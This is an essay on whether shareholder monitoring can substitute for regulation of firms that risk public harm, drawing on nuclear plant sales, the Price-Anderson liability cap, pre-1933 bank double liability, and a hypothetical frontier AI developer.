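# Whether shareholder monitoring can replace regulation of firms that put the public at risk

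## The argument for relying on shareholders, and what it assumes

Shareholder monitoring is the way a company's owners watch and correct its managers. They vote, sell their shares, sue, replace directors and set managers' pay. They do this because managers' mistakes cost them money. Some economists and lawyers argue that if an accident would cost the owners a lot, they will make sure that managers prevent accidents, and will do so more cheaply and with better information than a government inspector could.

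Shareholder monitoring faces its hardest test at companies that can harm people who neither own their shares nor do business with them, such as nuclear operators, banks, chemical manufacturers, aircraft makers and oil companies. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality; a plainer name is public harm. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general AI models, are the newest companies of this kind, and many of their investors hope to gain from rapid development. In each case, the question is whether shareholders will restrain a company when other people would bear much of the damage.

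### How owners watch managers

Thousands of people and funds own a large company, but a few salaried managers run it. The managers may want a bigger company, easier work or more job security than the owners would choose, and they know far more about the business than any owner does.

An unhappy shareholder's simplest option is to sell. One sale changes little, but many sales lower the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of the managers' own shares. Shareholders also elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, and can vote directors out or back rival candidates. Through the board, shareholders set managers' pay, usually with a large part of it in shares or options, so that managers gain and lose as shareholders do. If managers run a company badly enough, its share price falls below what it would be worth under better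 managers. A bidder can then offer the shareholders a premium, buy control and install new managers.

Shareholders can also sue, but this is slower. In a derivative suit, they bring a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors for harming it. Any money they win normally goes to the company. The court therefore measures the harm by what the company lost, and the people who live next to the plant get nothing from the suit.

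Some companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose that directors must balance against shareholders' returns. This form legally protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of safety. It does much less for the public, because in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for balancing the two badly.

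### The case for owners over officials

Most people with a claim on a company, such as workers, lenders and suppliers, are owed a set amount. Shareholders receive whatever remains. They are the first to lose money when the company wastes it or pays damages, and they gain when it saves, so they have a financial stake that inspectors don't have.

Each owner doesn't need to know much, either. Anyone who discovers a danger that other investors have missed can profit by selling before they find out, and the sale lowers the price. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, groups market prices with prediction markets as ways to pool scattered information. A pension fund with no engineers can still notice that the price has dropped and ask why.

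Officials, by contrast, tend to act late. Industrialisation began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, but Simkovic recounts that American researchers started to study the links between air pollution and health only in the 1950s, and federal regulation followed in the 1970s. People inside the industry had probably understood the danger earlier. His other example, tobacco, supports the monitoring argument less well. Many tobacco company scientists believed by the 1950s that smoking was harmful, yet as late as 1999 the industry was still telling the public that nobody had proved it. The insiders knew first but kept it to themselves, and a shareholder who relies on what the company discloses is in much the same position as the regulator.

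In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) describes companies that differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own potential for harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everybody, and the best one is the level of care that suits the average company. Companies that are safer than average then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous ones spend too little. If companies had to pay for the harm they did, each would match its precautions to the harm it could do.

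These complaints also have some force for AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) on balance prefers regulation to lawsuits, but concedes that rule-makers may fail to keep pace with the technology, will probably know much less than the companies, and may come under their undue influence, which economists call capture. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from similar premises: regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. It also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, a premise that the argument for shareholder monitoring cannot include.

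The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) argue in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that even scattered shareholders could make managers careful if the law made shareholders pay for all the damage their company does. Share prices would then reflect whatever investors knew about possible accidents, so the pressures that already make managers care about the share price would make them care about accidents too. Shareholders would ask for more information about risky policies, and managers and outside analysts would supply it.

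Supporters of making shareholders liable for damage beyond a company's assets argue that shareholders' lack of influence over managers is no reason to exempt them. A company with $2 billion in net assets might do $3 billion of damage. If shareholders should escape the last $1 billion because they cannot influence managers, they should also escape the first $2 billion, and listed companies should never pay damages, which almost nobody believes. Even if nobody could control managers, the liability would still have some effect. Investors who expect to pay for accidents demand a higher return from dangerous industries, so fewer dangerous companies get started.

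Hansmann and Kraakman thought that accident risks might be cheaper for investors to monitor than other business risks, because liability insurers already assess them and could sell those assessments to the stock market. This is persuasive for factory fires and oil spills, where insurers have years of claims to study, but much less so for a kind of disaster that has never happened, where they have none.

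A larger problem is that every step of Hansmann and Kraakman's answer assumes that shareholders bear the full cost of an accident. Under current law, they bear only part of it. Hansmann and Kraakman were arguing for a change in the law that would make shareholders bear all of it, and their confidence in monitoring depends on that change.

### Where the owners' loss stops

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only the money they put into their shares. Someone who buys $1,000 of stock in a company that later poisons a city can lose at most $1,000. The rule has had exceptions, such as for American bank shareholders, who once had to pay in a second time when their bank failed, but it has applied to companies in general for more than a century.

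Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, lists the benefits that the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel claimed for limited liability: investors have less need to monitor the company and one another, they can trade shares freely, and they can spread their savings across many companies. The first benefit is hard to reconcile with a policy that relies on shareholders to monitor companies.

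The rule matters most when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay the full damages for a harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since either way they can lose only the $30,000 they have. Its example for companies is an electric utility with assets of $100 million. The utility may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, just because it could never pay for most of that damage. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on running it safely.

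The algebra is short. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · h

But a company with assets y, whose victims will sue with probability q, minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm is larger than the company, making it larger still changes nothing. A company with $100 billion takes the same care against a disaster of $200 billion as against one of $20,000 billion.

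An accident can cost owners money even without a lawsuit. Customers may leave, lenders may charge more, and the company's reputation may never recover. These losses can be heavy, and they can make owners careful where courts are slow. But they also come out of the value of the shares, which cannot fall below zero.

Hansmann and Kraakman report that by 1991, claims from people made ill by asbestos had bankrupted eleven major companies. When one of them, Johns-Manville, was reorganised, $1.7 billion, most of what the company was worth, went into a trust for victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The unsettled claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

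Insurance could fill some of the gap, but companies have less reason to buy it when the harm they could cause exceeds their assets. If the person with $30,000 took out full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne anyway. In Shavell's model, an injurer who does not mind risk for its own sake buys no cover when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Insurance may also make a company less careful, unless the insurer can see what precautions it takes. An insurer can check that a plant has installed a safety valve more easily than it can tell how well the operators are trained.

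Companies can also deliberately reduce how much victims can collect. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous-waste firms that put their dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries, each with few assets for a victim to claim. Borrowing instead of selling shares has a similar effect, because lenders share what a bankrupt company has left and secured lenders are paid before victims. A company can also close down and distribute its assets to shareholders before the harm comes to light. American state law typically let victims pursue shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolved, but asbestos took ten or twenty years to cause harm.

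Schley calls limited liability a phantom problem and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. He argues that insurers, lenders and directors police companies well enough to protect accident victims too. He also points out that share prices in California did not rise when the state introduced limited liability, though they should have if the rule had let owners push costs onto strangers. Most companies will never do more damage than they can pay for, so limited liability hardly matters for them. But asbestos claimants are one example of the victims Schley asks about, and settlements hide others. People with $10 billion of injuries may accept $2.5 billion from a company worth $3 billion, since they could never collect much more, and no bankruptcy appears in the records. Insurers and lenders also provide less protection than they seem to, because an insurer can lose no more than the policy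 limit and a lender no more than the loan. Neither has any more reason than the shareholders to worry about damage beyond that.

The oil industry provides a better reason for caution about the theory. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its cargo off Alaska in 1989, Shell announced that it would use independent contractors to ship crude, to avoid liability for spills. Brooks, of Northwestern University, found that contracting out nonetheless decreased across the industry. A contractor close to insolvency has little reason to be careful, and a careless contractor can create more liability for the company that hired it than it takes away. Judgment-proof companies usually take too little care, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* explains that they can sometimes take too much. This can happen only where precautions make an accident less likely, not where they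 only make it less severe.

### What liability does worse than regulation, and better

Shareholders mostly pass on a cost that somebody else has imposed. When a court makes a company pay for harm, the share price falls, and shareholders put pressure on the managers. Monitoring therefore largely shares the strengths and weaknesses of liability. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, reduced the choice between liability and regulation to four matters: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

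Companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a regulator that sees a whole industry may know something about the general danger that no single company knows. In an extension of his model, Shavell lets the regulator use that knowledge to correct companies that underestimate the risk. A single standard is also less wasteful when companies are alike, so it may suit a handful of AI developers building similar systems better than thousands of dissimilar factories.

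When the possible harm is very large, companies' limited ability to pay damages favours regulation. A safety rule binds a poor company as firmly as a rich one, because both must comply before anything goes wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the threat of damages cannot give a frontier AI company a proper incentive to avoid harms greater than the company's worth.

Firms may also escape suit for many modern risks, because pollution spreads out and illness can have several causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI model to help steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Judges also sometimes find ways to limit damages they consider enormous.

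Whether liability or regulation costs less to run is harder to judge. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and the parties' own time for each dollar that reaches a victim. But this money is spent only after harm occurs, whereas regulators must also pay to inspect safe plants. Shavell (2012) argues that this gives liability for negligence a built-in advantage, and that courts can afford to examine a company's conduct more closely than a regulator can. This saves money for ordinary accidents, but when the harm is a one-time disaster, courts examine the company's conduct only after it has happened.

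For these reasons, Shavell thought the law is mostly right to leave everyday accidents mainly to liability and to set direct rules for activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

### An example with an AI developer

A hypothetical example shows why shareholders may not be even a weak safeguard against very large harms, and why strengthening their oversight may not help.

Suppose that an AI developer is worth $100 billion. Moving faster would gain it $5 billion but raise the chance of a disaster by 0.9 percentage points. The disaster would do $2 trillion of damage in all and would wipe out the company.

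The owners gain the $5 billion and expect to lose 0.9% of $100 billion, or $0.9 billion, for an expected net gain of $4.1 billion. Society as a whole, including the owners, gains the same $5 billion but expects to lose 0.9% of $2,000 billion, or $18 billion, for an expected net loss of $13 billion. The owners know the odds exactly and have weighed them correctly against everything they could lose.

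In the example, every improvement in the shareholders' control over the managers makes the public less safe. Left alone, the managers might well have been cautious. Hansmann and Kraakman note that a manager may fear a disaster more than the shareholders do, because managers cannot spread their careers across many companies as investors spread their savings. They also note that companies use pay to offset this timidity. Shareholders who elect attentive directors and grant the chief executive more stock will therefore get the faster schedule.

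With the same gain and odds, the owners would reject the plan if the company were worth more than about $556 billion, because 0.9% of that is $5 billion. Owners of a large company therefore have more reason to be careful than owners of a small one, though they would still accept some gambles that are bad for everyone else. The figures also assume that the owners hold nothing else that the disaster would damage, which is untrue of an index fund. They further assume that the $5 billion is a real gain to society. If the developer merely took it from a slower rival, society would lose the full $18 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that one developer's carelessness may weaken its competitors' incentive to be careful.

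### The four conditions

Shareholders can restrain a company from harming the public only if they bear the cost of the harm, can see the risk, have the power to act on it, and can act in time. The shareholders in the example met every condition except the first, and meeting the other three made matters worse.

Each of the other conditions can fail by itself. Owners may not see a risk that managers hide, or that nobody has yet learned to measure. Their power also depends on who else holds shares. An investor with a thousandth of a company who pays for an investigation keeps only a thousandth of the benefit, so small shareholders tend to leave the work to others. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can ignore them all. Large institutions are better placed to monitor managers, and they held about 45% of American shares by 1990. Time is perhaps the least discussed condition. Selling shares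 protects the seller but does nothing for the public if the harm has already happened. If a danger takes twenty years to appear, the managers who created it and the shareholders who approved it may have left by then. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that such distant losses influence managers today, except through the share price.

If shareholder monitoring is to replace regulation, a company must meet all four conditions, because no one else is checking. It can meet them much less strictly if monitoring only supplements regulation, since owners then need only add some care beyond what the rules require. In Shavell's model, liability and regulation work well together for most companies. The threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies beyond the legal minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it otherwise would and spare the safer ones needless expense. But this works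 only while companies can pay for a fair part of the harm they cause. When their assets are small enough relative to that harm, liability adds nothing to regulation, because no company does more than the rules require.

Good rules can help companies too. According to Schwartzstein and Shleifer, the standard view in the economics of law is that a government with working courts would seldom need to regulate. But they argue that when an innovation is worth more to society than to the innovator, safety standards set in advance can raise welfare by reducing the risk of litigation, and that complying with them should sometimes protect a company from lawsuits entirely. If a developer complied in exchange for this protection, its shareholders would have less to fear from an accident. The public would then depend more heavily on the standard being right and on a regulator able to enforce it.

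## Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

The most favourable evidence for shareholder monitoring comes from American nuclear power, an industry whose regulator can close a plant. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned all the country's power reactors, and state commissions set prices for most of these utilities. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the 103 reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

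### What the sales changed

Under the old system, a state commission let a utility charge enough to cover its operating costs and earn a return on its investment. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran more expensive plants instead, and the commission raised prices to match. Commissions could refuse to pass on the cost of bad management, but they rarely did, so customers paid for most breakdowns. Commissions found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck, and they did not want to seem to be pushing an unsafe reactor back into service.

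The new owners earned the market price while a reactor ran and nothing while it was idle. According to Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, the sales moved the cost of poor operation from customers to shareholders. Each extra hour of operation brought a typical plant about $120,000 in profit. At that rate, a month's closure would cost the owner about $86 million, and a year's closure more than $1 billion.

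Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% improvement in nuclear plants' operating performance, worth $2.5 billion a year. Most of the gain came from shorter outages. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, used several more years of data and found the same effect of the sales on output.

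### Did safety suffer?

More output could have meant more danger, if the owners had achieved it by rushing repairs. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the reactors that changed hands with those that did not. Looking only at the sold reactors would have been misleading, because the whole industry was becoming safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, reports that over 22 years the number of times plants had to activate their safety systems fell by about nine-tenths. Hausman therefore estimated

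effect of the sales = (change at sold reactors) − (change at unsold reactors)

If emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at unsold ones, half of the improvement at the sold reactors would have happened anyway. Only the other half, 0.2 shutdowns a year, would count as an effect of the sales.

Hausman used four measures of safety: "initiating events" (malfunctions that lead to an unplanned emergency shutdown), fires, the NRC's enforcement actions for more serious violations, and workers' radiation exposure. In Hausman's summary, all four improved at the sold plants relative to the others, even though the sold plants also ran for more hours. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the results held up when Hausman varied the calculation.

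Davis and Wolfram (2011), a preliminary version of the output study, counts 831 emergency shutdowns between 1999 and 2009, or about 0.73 per reactor per year. It estimates that the sales reduced emergency shutdowns by about 30%, but a difference that large would turn up about nine times in a hundred even if the sales had no effect, and economists usually want that figure below five. The data do rule out an increase of more than about 5%.

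The comparison also assumes that the two groups of reactors would have changed in the same way without the sales. This is more plausible because states mostly made the decision to sell. In every state but Michigan, either all the reactors changed hands or none did, so buyers had little chance to pick those most likely to improve. But ten reactors had closed for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, after NRC inspectors found dozens of problems at several plants, and seven of those ten were later sold. A reactor that had just been through a forced overhaul might have run better under any owner. In a check that covered output but not safety, Davis and Wolfram left out these long closures and found that the gain in output shrank but remained large.

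Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the safety result more directly. They re-examined emergency shutdowns, corrected what they saw as problems in the methods and data, and found a much smaller and less significant effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Their re-analysis did not cover fires, enforcement actions or radiation exposure. Hausman (2019) replied to their points in *Comment*.

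The improvement depends on two years of data, so it is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. The evidence doesn't support the critics' prediction either, since neither study found that emergency shutdowns became more common. Output probably rose a good deal while everyday safety stayed about the same or improved slightly, which is still a good result for companies that many people expected to cut corners.

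### Why owners paid for upkeep

Hausman's explanation starts from how profitable a nuclear plant is to run once it is built. Construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear power. Fuel cost about $7 per megawatt-hour when power typically sold for $60, so almost every hour of operation is profitable. Worn equipment or poor training makes a malfunction more likely. The malfunction may stop the reactor, or the NRC may judge the plant unsafe and order it to close. The owner then earns nothing from the plant but still has to pay for staff and repairs, so it makes sense to spend money on maintenance beforehand.

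At $120,000 an hour, a six-month closure costs about $526 million. A $10 million repair is worth making if it lowers the chance of such a closure by just two percentage points. A utility that could pass the loss on to its customers had much less reason to make the repair.

The fear of a meltdown gives owners a far weaker reason to improve safety. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, assumed that a reactor had a 0.03% chance of a serious accident each year and that a new safety system would cut that risk by a tenth. If a meltdown would cost the owner $5 billion, the system saves it an expected $150,000 a year, little more than an hour's profit. If the meltdown would also do $100 billion of damage to the public, the same system is worth another $3 million a year to everyone else.

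The threat of closure fills part of this gap, but only if someone can carry it out. Hausman says that the mechanism relies heavily on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. Without the NRC, an owner would lose income only from faults that stop the reactor. A faulty backup pump, for example, would not reduce the owner's income until an emergency in which it was needed.

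Other research also suggests the regulator mattered. Hewlett (1996), in *Economic and Regulatory Factors Affecting the Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plants*, attributed the earlier rapid growth in operating and maintenance costs mainly to the NRC's increased activity. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that the regulator reviewed for longer before licensing them to operate later had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, though it held with many controls.

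The cost of a shutdown can also work against safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel on the head of the reactor vessel. According to the Public Interest Network's *Unacceptable Risk* (2012), only three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel was left to contain the high-pressure steam. A reactor can keep running while this kind of damage gets worse, so an owner who loses $120,000 for every idle hour has a reason to delay shutting down for an inspection.

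Hausman adds that the incentive may fail at a plant that is about to close for good. An owner with few years of profit left to protect may skip repairs that would once have paid for themselves, and then only the regulator can insist on them.

### What small incidents can reveal about a meltdown

Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a very large one. This assumption is partly reasonable, since poor maintenance can cause both. But the Davis-Besse reactor came close to a serious accident because of a fault that a count of emergency shutdowns would not have revealed.

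The absence of meltdowns after the sales is also weak evidence that the sales did not raise the risk. If they had doubled the 0.03% annual risk at all 48 reactors, that would be a terrible outcome, but it would add only about 0.14 expected meltdowns in ten years. Most likely, a decade would pass without a meltdown, and the record would look the same as if nothing had changed.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that nuclear accidents worldwide were becoming less frequent but more severe. It put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at $166 billion and estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly every 60 to 150 years.

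Owners also have more reason to prevent a meltdown than to protect the neighbours if one happens. A meltdown would destroy their reactor, but they would bear very little of the damage outside the plant, which depends largely on whether the containment building holds in the radiation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* draws on a book by Kenneth Bergeron about plants with smaller containment buildings. As one would expect from these incentives, Bergeron described owners who took costly measures to make such accidents less likely but were reluctant to improve how the containment would perform if one happened.

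### The cap on what owners pay

Limited liability protects only the shareholders, but the federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps what the company itself owes the public for an accident, so even a company that could pay more does not have to.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. The owner must first buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site, the most that insurers offer. If the damage is greater, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a surcharge. With 95 participating reactors, the two layers together provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

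A company whose only reactor melted down would therefore pay about $166 million, or 1% of the $16.3 billion, and could spread this over six or seven years. Its insurers and the other reactor owners would pay the rest.

Dubin and Rothwell objected that the owner of the failed reactor pays the same assessment as everyone else. In their model, an owner may delay installing a safety system because it will get cheaper as other companies buy it. With an assessment of $65 million per reactor, the owner waits 3.58 years. If installing the system also cuts the owner's assessment by 30%, the wait falls to 1.65 years. The law still sets the same assessment for every large reactor.

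Private insurers adjust their premiums for safety, but the sums are small. In 1987, they could raise a reactor's premium by up to 30% for a poor safety record. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million in 2025. A 30% surcharge on that would be about $330,000, less than three hours' profit at a typical plant.

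Profit-seeking owners would still have a lot to lose from an accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, but cleaning up the reactor was expected to cost $1 billion. State regulators also allowed the owner no earnings on the undamaged reactor next door until it restarted in October 1985. When most of the loss is on the site, as it was there, the owner's interests and the public's are fairly close. They are further apart in an accident like the one at Fukushima. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public there exceeded $90 billion, whereas owners' liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would stop at $47.8 billion.

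Supporters of the law argue that it gives victims a secure source of money and may pay them sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), argued that the law shields owners from most of the cost of a major accident, and so leaves the NRC to make sure that they don't cut corners. This worried Heyes, who was sceptical of regulators.

### Owners and the regulator together

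Some critics would remove both the federal safety rules and the financial protection. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, proposes letting private markets determine insurance and safety. It is right that the government weakens owners' incentives by capping their liability. But without the cap, limited liability would still protect shareholders, and insurers now offer only $500 million of cover per site against accidents that could do $100 billion of damage. Abolishing the regulator would also remove the threat of closure, which best explains why profit-seeking owners looked after their reactors.

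The nuclear case supports using owners alongside a strong regulator. After the sales, shareholders lost money when reactors sat idle, so they had good reason to want well-run plants. They already had the power to demand them by choosing managers and approving budgets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did much to meet the other three conditions for shareholder monitoring to work. By closing unsafe plants, it made owners bear a cost for dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. Its inspections and the daily status reports it requires from every reactor made some of the risk visible. Because it could act on a defect before an accident, owners bore the cost while there was still time to make repairs. It could not make them bear the full cost of a meltdown, so the public still depends mainly on the NRC's own rules and inspections for protection against the worst accidents.

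## Bank shareholders before 1933 and before 2008

Federal law caps what American nuclear operators owe the public for an accident. For more than a century, by contrast, shareholders of a failed American bank could lose their investment and owe more money on top of that. Lawmakers abandoned this rule after 1933, and when large banks began to collapse in 2007, most of their shareholders had limited liability. Comparing the two periods gives some idea of how a bank's risks change with how much its owners can lose.

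### How double liability worked

Under double liability, shareholders of a failed bank could owe up to the face value of their shares, on top of the money they had invested. Someone who had paid $100 for a share with a face value of $100 could lose $200. Most American banks had the rule from 1817 onwards, and in the 1860s Congress imposed it on all national banks, which held federal rather than state charters. Senator Sherman, an architect of the national system, wanted the rule to "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations" (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*).

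Many states used double liability in place of a regulator because it cost them less. Of the 39 states that eventually adopted it, 32 did so before they had a banking department. Shareholders could not easily escape liability by selling their shares. Anyone who sold after the bank got into trouble was still liable, and in some states a seller remained liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay.

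Suppose a bank has $10 million of equity, all of which shareholders paid in at face value. It can take a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining $4 million and a 20% chance of losing $30 million.

| | If the gamble succeeds (80%) | If it fails (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with limited liability | +$4 million | −$10 million | +$1.2 million |
| Owners with double liability | +$4 million | −$20 million | −$0.8 million |
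| Owners and creditors together | +$4 million | −$30 million | −$2.8 million |

Owners with limited liability want to take the gamble because depositors and other creditors would bear $20 million of the loss. Double liability makes the owners pay another $10 million if the gamble fails, so they turn it down.

Real shareholders usually had less at stake than this. On average, capital paid in at face value made up only about half of a bank's equity. If the owners in the example owed only another $5 million, they would lose $15 million in a failure but still expect to gain $0.2 million from the gamble, so they would take it. The rule also did not compensate the wider public, such as workers whose employers could no longer borrow, because the money went to the bank's creditors.

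A regulator could instead have made owners put in more capital at the start, which would have helped the bank absorb losses. Under double liability, owners made the second payment only after the bank had failed, so the payment could not have kept it open. If banks with double liability failed less often, it must be because somebody behaved differently.

### Bank failures in the Depression

The Great Depression provides a test, because some states gave the banks they chartered limited liability while their neighbours imposed double liability. Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size, in six states of each kind, from the end of 1928 to February 1933. They counted a bank as distressed if it closed, even temporarily, if another bank took it over, or if it had to sell new shares to replace lost capital.

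Just under 29% of the banks with double liability became distressed, compared with about 37% of those with limited liability. The comparison used eight pairs of areas, because some states straddled two Federal Reserve districts, and banks with limited liability had the higher distress rate in all eight. Chance alone would produce an average gap this large about three times in a hundred.

A deeper local slump could also have caused more failures in some states. To account for this, the researchers paired neighbouring areas in the same Federal Reserve district where national banks had failed at similar rates. National banks had double liability everywhere, so their failures showed how badly the Depression had hit each area. When the researchers also subtracted the remaining difference in national bank failure rates, the gap grew from 8.4 to about 10 percentage points. This estimate is less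 certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The states might also have differed in their other banking rules. Aldunate and colleagues scored each state's lending restrictions and the quality of its regulator, and compared the states' rules on reserves, capital and branches. States with limited liability were not systematically laxer. Controlling for all these differences together reduced the gap to 6.3 points, but twelve states are too few to separate so many influences reliably.

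The gap was at least as large among banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter. These banks could not choose between charters, which suggests that the gap did not arise simply because risky banks chose state charters to get limited liability.

In 1928, the two groups of banks had similar amounts of debt and cash relative to their size, but those with limited liability had probably made riskier loans or gambled more desperately after their first losses. The reasons banks reported for permanent closures support this. Overdue loans accounted for most of the extra closures under limited liability, and runs by depositors accounted for only about 30% as many as overdue loans did.

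Aldunate and colleagues suspect that double liability worked mainly through managers and directors, who typically owned a lot of their bank's stock. *Eugene White on banking*, a blog post, describes a national bank whose six outside directors met twice a week to review its loans. Together they held only 343 of its 30,000 shares, but one of them held 213. If each share had a face value of $100, that director could have owed $21,300 had the bank failed. Aldunate and colleagues also cite research by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, which found that New England banks in the 1870s made riskier loans when their managers had less personal liability.

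If this conjecture is right, the Depression result is weaker support for shareholder monitoring than it first appears. Owners who run a bank can restrain it without monitoring anyone else, but outside shareholders with the same liability must find out what the managers are doing and persuade them to change it.

### Whether depositors watched less

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, found no sign that double liability made banks more cautious before the Depression. They studied 302 banks in New York and New Jersey, all Federal Reserve members subject to the same rules on capital, reserves and branches. Only the 58 state-chartered banks in New Jersey had limited liability. The researchers measured how those 58 differed from New Jersey's national banks, then subtracted the corresponding difference in New York, where both state and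 national banks had double liability.

Limited liability had no detectable effect on how much cash or capital banks held relative to their assets between December 1925 and June 1929. The estimates aren't precise enough to show that the effect was zero, but they suggest that it was small.

Their explanation is that double liability also made depositors less watchful. Without federal deposit insurance, depositors had good reason to withdraw their money if they heard that a bank was making bad loans, and the fear of losing deposits gave managers a reason to be careful. Depositors had less reason to withdraw when shareholders could be made to help repay them.

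Suppose a depositor can withdraw $100 today or wait and receive $110, and hears that the bank has a 10% chance of failing and losing everything. If shareholders have limited liability, waiting is worth 90% of $110, or $99, so the depositor withdraws. If shareholders would have to cover $20 of each $100 deposit after a failure, waiting is worth $2 more, or $101, so the depositor stays. Protecting depositors therefore removes some of the pressure on managers, which in theory can cancel out the owners' greater caution.

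Depositors seemed to notice the difference in shareholder liability. During the Depression, the New Jersey banks with limited liability lost an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months, after allowing for their cash and capital. They also had to pay more to attract deposits. In 1925 and 1927, almost all of them offered a top interest rate of 4%, while most national banks in the state offered no more than 2%.

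The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that banks' cash and capital before the Depression were much the same under either rule. Aldunate and colleagues also counted failures, which can reveal bad loans that don't show on a balance sheet. They read the withdrawals differently, as a sign that banks with limited liability were in worse health. The studies also mostly covered different banks, since only about a tenth of the banks in the larger study belonged to the Federal Reserve. Federal restrictions on lending may have given owners of member banks less choice over how much risk to take.

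Other research is mixed. Aldunate and colleagues report that Grossman, who compared whole states between 1892 and 1930, found more bank failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer during crises. Mitchener, using county figures for 1929 to 1933, found no clear relationship. The larger study is the best evidence available because it matched individual banks much more closely. It suggests that double liability made banks somewhat safer. More than a quarter of the banks with double liability still got into trouble.

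### Why the rule disappeared

Double liability was least popular during the Depression, when it mattered most. Many shareholders had to make the second payment just as they were running out of money, and many had played no part in managing the bank. Their anger grew into a political movement against the rule. Federal deposit insurance and closer government supervision seemed to protect depositors well enough without it, and lawmakers soon repealed it. The legal scholars Macey and Miller later called the repeal a mistake, and some economists have proposed bringing the rule back.

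In Britain, the City of Glasgow Bank, whose shareholders had unlimited liability, collapsed in 1878. Many of them became insolvent, including small shareholders. According to Goodhart and Postel-Vinay (2024), public concern about them led directly to an 1879 law that prepared the way for limited liability for all shareholders.

British insurance companies gave up extended liability more gradually. Turner (2024), in *Why did shareholder liability disappear?*, reports that in 1880 the average insurer's shareholders could owe another £5.67 for every £1 they had invested. By 1930 the figure was £1.39, and by 1975 no British insurer had any such liability. Nearly all the companies had dropped it decades before the government began to protect policyholders, so new regulation does not explain the decline. Records from one large insurer also show that its shareholders could easily have paid if called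 on, which rules out inability to pay as the cause.

Turner and three colleagues concluded that size was the main reason. The liability was expensive because investors demanded a higher return for the extra risk. Companies kept it because it reassured customers that they would honour their policies, but as the companies grew, customers needed less reassurance.

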